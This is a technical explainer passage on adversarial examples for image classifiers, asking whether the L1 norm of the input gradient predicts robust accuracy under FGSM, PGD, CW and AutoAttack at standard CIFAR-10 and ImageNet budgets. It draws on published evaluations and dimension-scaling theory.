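# Does first-order gradient analysis predict adversarial vulnerability at standard attack budgets?

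## What does a first-order analysis predict?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to see, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers. A first-order analysis estimates how vulnerable such a classifier is, using little computation. It takes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the unaltered image, treats the loss as linear around that image, and calculates how much a small change to the pixels could increase the loss.

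The idea goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argued that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions, and that linear functions of many inputs are easy to attack. The paper argued against the common guess at the time that networks fail because they are so nonlinear.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how much the attacker may change the image. The usual test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks commonly used in this test (PGD, attacks on the CW loss, and the AutoAttack ensemble) do not rely only on the gradient at the clean image, so they can find harmful changes that a single gradient misses.

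### Scores, losses and margins

A classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and it labels the image with the class that has the highest logit. The logits are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

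The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The model's prediction is correct as long as the margin is positive. Chan's (2020) lecture notes on attacks describe the attacker's goal in the same terms, as moving an image into class t by making t's score at least as high as every other class's. The CW loss is the margin with its sign reversed.

The input gradient, written g below, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels' colour values, with the network's weights held fixed. Its entry g_i is the rate at which the loss changes as colour value i increases. Training instead uses the derivative of the same loss with respect to the weights.

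Three norms measure the size of a change δ to the image. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length. If every one of the image's 3,072 colour values changes by 8/255, the L-infinity norm of δ is 0.031, the L2 norm is 1.74 and the L1 norm is 96.4. A budget, written ε, caps one of these norms. The 8/255 budget caps the L-infinity norm, so the attacker may change all the colour values at once, each by up to 8/255.

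*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines two measures of vulnerability. Adversarial vulnerability is the probability that some change within the budget alters the label the classifier assigns to a randomly drawn image. Adversarial damage is the average increase in the loss after the attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the damage is the drop in accuracy, and robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains. Vulnerability is at least as large as that drop, because it also counts already misclassified images that the attacker moves to a different wrong class.

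Both definitions refer to the worst change within the budget, which nobody can compute efficiently for a typical network. Any attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the true risk, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) points out. A first-order estimate, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

### From the gradient to the damage

The error count has no useful derivative, so the analysis works with the cross-entropy loss L. Taylor's first-order expansion replaces L near the clean image by its tangent:

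L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here d is the number of inputs. The attacker wants to make the sum on the right as large as possible while keeping every δ_i between −ε and ε. The entries do not constrain one another, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where g_i is positive the best choice is δ_i = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is δ_i = −ε. Either way that input contributes ε|g_i|. Adding up gives the central formula:

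largest predicted rise in loss = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

To first order, an L-infinity attack of size ε should raise the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient g. The perturbation δ = ε · sign(g) achieves this increase, and Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). No attack within the budget can beat FGSM if the loss is linear throughout it, but other attacks may do better if the loss is not linear.

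Other budgets lead to other norms of the gradient. Under an L2 budget, the best δ is parallel to g, so it changes inputs more where the gradient is steeper, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. Under an L1 budget, the best δ changes only the input with the steepest gradient, and the predicted rise is ε times the largest absolute entry of g. In general, the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g · v over all v with size at most 1 in the budget's norm. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves this by writing δ as εv and taking ε outside the maximum, which leaves the dual norm by definition. For an L_p budget, the dual norm is L_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which Zhao (2026) derives from Hölder's inequality in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

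Two gradients with the same L2 norm can give very different predictions under an L-infinity budget. Suppose both have an L2 norm of 1, but one is concentrated on a single colour value and the other is spread evenly over all 3,072. Their L1 norms are 1 and 55.4, so at 8/255 the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.03 for the first and 1.74 for the second. The L2 norm of the gradient is therefore the wrong measure for comparing networks under an L-infinity attack.

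*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the signed-gradient step comes within a term of order ε² of the best possible attack. At 8/255, ε² is about 0.001, but the error of the first-order estimate can still be large because the step changes thousands of inputs at once. For a smooth loss, the second-order term is half the squared L2 length of the step times the curvature of the loss along it. The step's L2 length is 1.74, so a curvature of 1 in that direction would add about 1.5 to the loss, nearly as much as the whole first-order rise in the evenly spread example.

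Many networks are not smooth in this sense. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, have logits that are exactly linear within each of many small regions. The gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does, which weakens the case for assuming linearity along it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size, but interpret their experiments as showing that the first-order term dominates in practice.

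### A worked example

Suppose there are only two classes and the classifier computes a single linear score, w · x + b, which is positive for the correct class. The score is then the margin. Let there be 3,072 inputs, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The L1 norm of w is 30.72. Under the worst change of 8/255 the score falls by

8/255 × 30.72 = 0.96

If random noise replaces the attacker, shifting each input independently and uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, the upward and downward pushes on the score mostly cancel. The expected shift in the score is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.01 × (8/255)/√3 × √3072, or about 0.01. Although the noise has the same range as the attack, it typically shifts the score only about 1/96 as much.

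Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can change each of n inputs by up to ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with n even though the cap on each input stays the same. They also tested noise as a defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM examples. Training on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel reduced this only to 86.2 percent.

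*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) quantifies the difference between random noise and adversarial changes for L2 distances. For a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label, or about 55 times as long for 3,072 inputs. An attacker confined to a random subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one. The same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers if the curvature of their decision boundaries is small enough.

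Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on the starting score. For a linear classifier, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is exactly the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. An image with a score of 0.5 can be misclassified with a perturbation of 0.5/30.72, or about 4/255, which is well inside the budget. An image with a score of 3 stays correctly classified until about 25/255. Predicting a misclassification therefore requires both the gradient norm and the margin.

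The score in this example is linear, so a first-order estimate is exact for the score but not for the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s, and its gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, up to sign, times the probability of the wrong class. At a score of 3 that probability is 0.047, so the formula predicts that the worst change of 8/255 will raise the loss by 0.046, but the loss actually rises by 0.074. Although FGSM finds the best attack here, the first-order estimate of the increase is more than a third too low because the loss curves upward as the score falls.

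Logistic regression is the standard example of such a classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on one trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent on clean digits to 99 percent at ε = 0.25, a very large budget that is tolerable only because these images are almost pure black and white. For deep networks FGSM is an approximation, but it still drove a convolutional network to an 87 percent error rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1. The inputs were rescaled, so this ε is not directly comparable with 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their linear account. The result is evidence that the gradient points in a harmful direction, but it doesn't establish how much more damage a better attack would do.

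Larger images should increase vulnerability, though by less than εmn suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that a neuron with d inputs starts training with weights proportional in size to 1/√d, so the first-order damage grows like √d rather than d. An ImageNet photograph at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the predicted shift is 7 times as large, rather than the 49 times predicted with weights of fixed size. Their proof covers only networks at the start of training.

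### One gradient or many

"First-order" has two uses in this literature. A first-order analysis computes one gradient, at the clean image, and assumes that it stays the same throughout the budget. A first-order attack uses no information except gradients, but it can compute any number of them, at different points. PGD, the standard example, repeatedly computes the gradient at its current point, takes a small gradient-sign step, and projects the result back into the budget if it falls outside.

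Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call PGD a universal first-order adversary and conjecture that no other attack restricted to gradients will do significantly better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks of the same kind as "non-first-order". The difference is only in terminology. Mądry and colleagues classify attacks by the information they use, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues classify them by whether a single linear expansion describes them.

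The difference between a first-order attack and a first-order analysis matters because a model can be robust to first-order attacks without having a linear loss. PGD can follow a curved loss uphill, whereas a first-order analysis ignores the curvature. FGSM is an attack that only applies the first-order analysis. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), strongly discourages using FGSM for attack or defence because it works only if local information at the image predicts the model's behaviour in the surrounding neighbourhood.

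### Four things that "predicts" can mean

To say that the gradient predicts adversarial vulnerability is to make at least one of four claims, and they can fail separately.

The most literal prediction is that attacking an image raises its loss by about ε‖g‖₁. This estimate is moderately wrong even for logistic regression, and it can be much further off for a network whose logits are nonlinear within the attack budget.

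A weaker claim, about direction only, is that the worst change should look like ε · sign(g), however high the loss is at that point. This holds exactly for logistic regression. For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues reported early signs that it may fail. Some of the adversarial changes they found had a negative inner product with the clean gradient, which should lower the loss under a linear approximation, and the correlation with the gradient weakened as the changes grew.

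Much practical use of gradient norms relies on a ranking, in which images or models with larger gradients fail first under attack. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) states that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the same formula to compare images: at a fixed ε, the predicted rise in loss varies between images only because their gradient norms differ. For whole models, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) still reports the average L1 norm of the input gradients alongside accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The ranking can be correct even if the predicted rises are far too small, as it would be if every actual rise were five times the prediction.

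Finally, the formula suggests that making the gradient smaller causes the network to become robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images amounts, to first order, to adding a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss, since the attacked half contributes L + ε‖g‖₁ and the clean half contributes L. This equivalence applies to small ε. A correlation between gradient size and vulnerability across ordinarily trained networks cannot establish the causal claim, because training against the penalty may flatten the loss at the images themselves while leaving it free to climb steeply a short distance away.

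## How are PGD, CW and AutoAttack run at 8/255?

Testing any of these claims means comparing the gradient with the result of an attack, and attacks vary widely in strength and in how much computation they need. A first-order analysis takes one forward and one backward pass per image. PGD with 20 steps takes about 20 of each, and AutoAttack can take several thousand passes in total.

### Projected gradient descent

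PGD looks for a point within the budget where the loss is high. At 8/255, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an attacker runs it as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the budget, by adding to each colour value its own random number between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
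4. Project back into the budget: wherever a colour value is now more than 8/255 from its clean value, reset it to exactly 8/255 away.
5. Clip every colour value to the range 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then check the label.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 5 is

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping together. Under an L2 budget the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole change if it has become too long. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points, called restarts, and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

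Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with 7 steps of size 2/255 and tested it with 20 steps of the same size. Result tables usually put the number of steps after the name, as in PGD-20 or PGD-50. Their network's accuracy was lower against attacks with more steps, at 56.1 percent under single-step FGSM, 50.0 percent under PGD-7 and 45.8 percent under PGD-20. On MNIST, where the budget was 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2 percent with 40 steps and one start to 89.3 percent with 100 steps and 20 starts.

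If the loss were linear within the budget, the gradient's signs would be the same everywhere, and PGD would move each colour value in one direction until it reached the edge of the budget. Even from a random start at the opposite edge, 16/255 away, this would take only eight steps of 2/255, so PGD-20 would always end at the FGSM point. The 10.3-point difference between FGSM and PGD-20 on this network therefore comes from gradient signs that change inside the budget.

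Step 5 also makes the first-order prediction ε‖g‖₁ slightly too high for images with many pure white or pure black areas. A colour value already at full brightness can only go down, so the attacker gains nothing from it if its gradient entry is positive, but the formula counts that entry anyway.

It is harder to establish how close PGD comes to the worst point in the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is their main evidence that other gradient attacks won't do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, however many it has left. They gave PGD 1,000 iterations with seven different step sizes, and it settled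 at lower losses than their adaptive version reached. PGD's loss may therefore level off before it reaches the worst point.

### Two attacks called CW

The initials CW stand for Carlini and Wagner, but they refer to two different procedures.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out to find the smallest change that makes a network assign a chosen wrong class t. Their attack has no budget. It minimises

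‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of class t, or zero once t has won. The constant c sets how much weight misclassification carries against the size of the change. If c is too small the image hardly moves, and if it is too large the attack succeeds with a needlessly big change, so the attacker searches for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. They kept the pixels valid by writing each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w.

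The CW attack outputs a distance for each image. It has versions for the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels. It became well known because it succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices of f before settling on this one. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, performed worst, and the best objectives found changes to the image about a third as large as those it found. They traced the problem to the conversion of logits into probabilities. For one objective built on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. Someone who measured the gradient only at the clean image would have concluded that these networks were almost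 impossible to attack.

The target class's logit, by contrast, rose almost linearly along the straight line from the clean image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. This is encouraging for a first-order analysis of logits, but it isn't a demanding test, because many steadily rising curves would also show a high correlation. The changes were also the smallest the attack could find, so the result doesn't show whether logits stay close to linear out to 8/255.

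Later work often uses the CW loss without the original attack's search. Mądry and colleagues ran 30 steps of PGD on the CW loss within the 8/255 budget and labelled the result "CW" in their table. Their network's accuracy under this attack was 46.8 percent, one percentage point higher than under PGD-20 on the cross-entropy loss.

In a table of robust accuracies at 8/255, "CW" normally means PGD on the CW loss. Such a table needs a fixed budget, whereas the original CW attack produces a distance for each image. Those distances could be converted to a robust accuracy by counting the images that need a change larger than 8/255, but only with the L-infinity version of the attack. That version also takes far more computation, with 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with 30 for PGD. A step count and a step size beside the name "CW" are good signs that the attack was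 PGD on the CW loss.

### AutoAttack

To run PGD, the evaluator has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first attack is APGD-CE, an adaptive form of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It runs for 100 steps. Its initial step size is twice the budget, so at 8/255 it can cross the whole permitted range in one step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far. Each step also includes part of the previous one as momentum.

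APGD-DLR uses the same procedure on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(true logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin from the CW loss, and the denominator corrects for scale. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes neither the predicted labels nor the DLR loss, but it can shrink the cross-entropy gradient at a correctly classified image until it rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient signs to follow. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of the DLR loss, running it once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

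Like the original CW attack, FAB looks for the smallest successful change. It makes a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and a target class, moves towards it, and repeats from the new point. In effect, it repeats a first-order analysis and corrects the error each time. Like APGD-DLR, it targets nine classes in turn.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, using only the network's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless.

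AutoAttack usually gives a lower robust accuracy than PGD, and Croce and Hein's measurements suggest that the loss function is a bigger reason than the adaptive step size. Across 43 models built to resist L-infinity attacks, average robust accuracy under the best standard version of PGD was 54.84 percent with cross-entropy and 50.42 percent with the CW loss. Adaptive steps with cross-entropy lowered the average only to 54.00 percent. Several badly broken defences are included in the average and account for part of the gap. The CW loss is also less dependable than the DLR loss. It left robust accuracy 21 points higher on one model, and never more than 5 points lower on any model.

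Combining attacks lowers the measured accuracy further, because different attacks succeed on different images. On a network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained, the four attacks separately left accuracies of 44.75, 44.28, 44.75 and 53.10 percent, and together they left 44.04 percent. The network's published accuracy under attack was 47.04 percent, so the usual PGD evaluation overestimated its robustness by only three points.

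Other published figures were much further off. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 points. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 69.62 percent accuracy under APGD-CE but only 26.93 percent under the full AutoAttack ensemble. For the one model whose accuracy was not lower, the original paper reported 52.81 percent under PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack gave 52.84 percent, so PGD with enough restarts and steps can match AutoAttack on some networks.

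Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and make no claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### The same networks under every attack

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran most of these attacks side by side on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their baseline is a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with ordinary adversarial training, and they compare it with copies that contain an extra module, either CAS or A3. CAS, from 2021, suppresses channels that seem to carry the attack. A3, their own proposal, rescales channels. Their PGD and CW attacks use a step size of 0.8/255, and their "CW" is a 30-step attack under the L-infinity budget.

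| Accuracy (percent) | Baseline | With CAS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.04 | 82.45 | 84.37 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 56.81 | 62.43 |
| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 50.02 | 58.66 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 48.93 | 57.01 |
| CW | 48.19 | 50.20 | 52.33 |
| Worst of the above, image by image | 46.05 | 46.97 | 51.04 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 43.40 | 47.28 |

A single gradient step lowers the baseline's accuracy by 28 points, and stronger attacks lower it by almost 13 more. Eighty additional PGD steps account for only 1.6 points of that further drop. Taking the worst result for each image lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points without any new attack, and AutoAttack then lowers it by 1.8 more.

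The differences between columns are a bigger problem for ranking defences. Adding CAS raises robust accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD-20 but lowers it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. A3 improves the PGD-20 result by 9.5 points but the AutoAttack result by only 3.0, so less than a third of the gain remains under the stronger attack. The problem is already visible in the CW column, where 30 steps on the CW loss reduce the A3 network's accuracy more than 100 steps on cross-entropy. This suggests that the module makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful to the attacker, in addition to whatever real robustness it provides.

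The choice of attack therefore affects any claim that gradients predict vulnerability. A gradient measure could agree closely with PGD-20 accuracy across a set of defences and still misrank some of them under AutoAttack. A measure based on the cross-entropy gradient is especially likely to agree with accuracy under an attack that follows that gradient.

### Where the budgets come from

The 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10 goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their networks with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They did not derive it from a study of human vision. Later researchers kept it, which lets them compare new defences with old ones. Some papers round 8/255 (about 0.0314) to 0.031, and Croce and Hein list the models from those papers separately.

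The customary L-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet photographs contain many more colour values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that first-order damage grows with the square root of the number of values for networks at the start of training. By this scaling, the damage at 4/255 on ImageNet is 3.5 times as large as at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The usual L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by only 2.3 levels out of 255. The same budget allows a change of about 127 levels to a single value. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out that single-value change but allows others with an L2 length of up to 1.74. Neither budget contains the other, so robust accuracy at L2 0.5 is weak evidence of robustness at 8/255.

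All these budgets approximate the requirement that a person would see the same picture. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and called for more comprehensive notions of it. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. A budget of 8/255 guarantees that no colour value moves by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range. It doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible, since a regular pattern on a plain background is easier to notice than the same amount of noise on grass. It also excludes some changes that people would overlook. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter the values along a sharp edge by 100 levels or more, while the budget allows only 8.

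An attacker who may change every value by more than half the brightness range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, as Mądry and colleagues point out, so no classifier could be robust at that budget. Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one could see. Standard budgets such as 8/255 are far larger than an attacker needs against an undefended network, and are used mainly to compare defended networks.

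### RobustBench and minimum-norm ensembles

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their AutoAttack accuracy at these fixed budgets. In 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model it lists the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any trusted evaluation. The second figure can be lower because specialised attacks sometimes succeed on images where AutoAttack fails.

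Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, report AutoAttack scores for 30 models, drawn from RobustBench and from the models' original sources. They used 1,000 images for each model, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The two most robust CIFAR-10 models kept 67.8 percent accuracy at 8/255, so a change of 8 levels still made them fail on almost a third of images. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation kept 59.53 percent. The most robust ImageNet model in the 2026 pool kept 53.9 percent at 4/255. The pool was selected, so the leaderboard may contain higher scores.

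Scionis and colleagues mainly set out to test AutoAttack itself. They object that testing at a single budget gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. They instead use minimum-norm attacks, which, like the original CW attack, look for the smallest change to each image that alters its predicted label. The robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images for which this smallest change is larger than the budget.

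They counted each forward or backward pass as one query and built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They selected the attacks using 17 models and tested the ensembles on the other 13. One component, a minimum-norm version of APGD, starts with a first-order estimate of the distance, computed using the dual norm of the gradient. It then uses later gradients to correct this estimate, shrinking the radius after each success and expanding it after each failure.

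At the standard L-infinity budgets, the new ensembles did not beat AutoAttack overall. With 12,000 queries, they matched or improved on it for 5 of the 13 test models, but on average they left robust accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, averaging from 192 per image on the weakest test model to 6,691 on one of the strongest. The range is wide because AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops an image once an attack has broken it. The first APGD run takes about 200 passes, which is enough to break a weak model, while an image that no attack breaks also goes through the 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

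A different set of attacks, with a larger query budget, found almost no vulnerability that AutoAttack had missed at 8/255, which is reassuring. But these attacks are all gradient-based, and several are related to AutoAttack's own components, so a defence that disrupts gradients could make them all fail.

The new method looks better when Scionis and colleagues compare entire curves, with its 12,000-query ensembles matching or beating AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under L-infinity attacks. The margins are small, since both methods come within about 2 percent of the best result from the full pool of attacks. They also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between about ten budgets, which introduces some error. The advantage is clearer under L2 attacks, where the new ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budgets and lowered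 the measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. AutoAttack's L2 figures therefore overstate robustness somewhat more than its L-infinity figures do.

When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the ten ImageNet models at a range of L-infinity budgets, every model moved by at least two places as the budget changed. No single number per model, whether a gradient norm or a robust accuracy, could reproduce all of those rankings.

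## How closely do gradient norms track attack success at small budgets?

At budgets of roughly 1/255, a network's average gradient norm is a good predictor of how often attacks on it succeed, at least among networks of the same design. The main evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The usual explanation, which predates these experiments, is that deep networks are close to linear, so a gradient measured at one point remains valid some distance away.

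### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues based their hypothesis on how people design networks. Nearly linear functions are easier to train, so designers favour components such as ReLU units. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, so designers tune them to stay mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle of their range. If the hypothesis is right, the near-linearity that makes these networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

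"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" moves one MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plots the ten logits of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The logits follow visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels stay the same over a wide range of step sizes. This counts against an earlier idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets, since the label would then flip back as the step grew. The plot covers only one image, though, and MNIST budgets are far larger than 8/255.

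The hypothesis could also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example built for one network fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that different networks learn roughly the same linear function. They built adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a stored point. On examples that both it and the maxout network misclassified, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3 percent. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

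### Why vulnerability grows with the square root of the dimension

The linear argument predicts that an attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept the reasoning but correct the growth rate. Some other theories also predict that larger inputs are harder to defend, but they assume data that spread evenly in all directions, which photographs don't. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so a higher-resolution image should if anything be easier to classify. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the networks.

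Their argument is easiest to follow for a single neuron connected to all d colour values. Its output is w · x, so if we treat that output as the loss, the gradient with respect to x is w.

1. Before training, the usual practice is to draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. This keeps the output at about the same size for any d, because d terms of size 1/√d with random signs add up to about √d × 1/√d = 1.
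2. An L-infinity attacker moves each colour value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The terms now add up instead of cancelling, and the output shifts by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.
3. To keep this shift constant as d grows, the weights would have to shrink like 1/d. But the output would then shrink too, and in a deep network the signal would fade from layer to layer until training became impossible.

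If the weights follow a normal distribution and the colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, the neuron's output is typically about 0.5 in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the worst change of 8/255 per value shifts the output by 1.4. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, with 196,608 values, the typical output is still 0.5 but the worst shift is 11.1.

The same growth appears under L2 attacks if the budget allows the same change per pixel at every image size, because the budget then grows like √d while the L2 norm of w stays near 1.

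Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the square-root law for deep networks under the following assumptions:

- Every neuron after the input layer has a ReLU, which switches off half of what it receives, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. This is a standard starting point known as He initialisation.
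- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional networks satisfy it except near the edges of the image.

In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all active paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When the sum is squared and averaged over random weights, the cross terms vanish. A path's expected contribution to the squared derivative is then the product of 1/(number of inputs) over the neurons along it. This is also the probability that a walk backwards from the output, choosing an incoming connection at random at each neuron, follows that path. Every such walk ends at a pixel, so the probabilities add up to 1, and by symmetry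 each pixel's share is 1/d. The derivative therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, as it does for the single neuron, regardless of the number and width of the layers.

Training breaks these assumptions because it makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for trained networks. The theorems also don't cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections violate the assumption about variances.

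One of their own tests shows that training can move a network far from the theory's predictions. The theory predicts that average-pooling layers, which replace a block of values with its mean, should shrink the gradient considerably. The test compared these layers with max-pooling and with strided convolutions, which skip positions, using 20 trained networks of each kind. The networks with average pooling were more robust at nearly the same accuracy, but less robust than predicted. After training, their gradients were about ten times as large as at the start.

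### One network design under several kinds of training

To check whether gradients explain the vulnerability of trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It had six convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by one fully connected layer. The copies differed in the training method and in its strength:

- a penalty on the L1 norm or the L2 norm of the loss gradient;
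- training on a mix of clean images and images changed by a one-step L-infinity or L2 attack;
- training with 7-step PGD from random starting points, with steps of one fifth of the training budget;
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which shrinks the differences between the gradients of the ten logits.

They also tried a variant of one-step training that accounts for how the attack itself changes with the image, but it made no significant difference.

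They then attacked every network with PGD at 0.5 percent of the pixel range and plotted the share of images whose predicted label changed against the average L1 norm of the loss gradient. The points fell close to a single curve, whichever method had produced the network, so a network's average gradient norm was nearly enough to predict its vulnerability.

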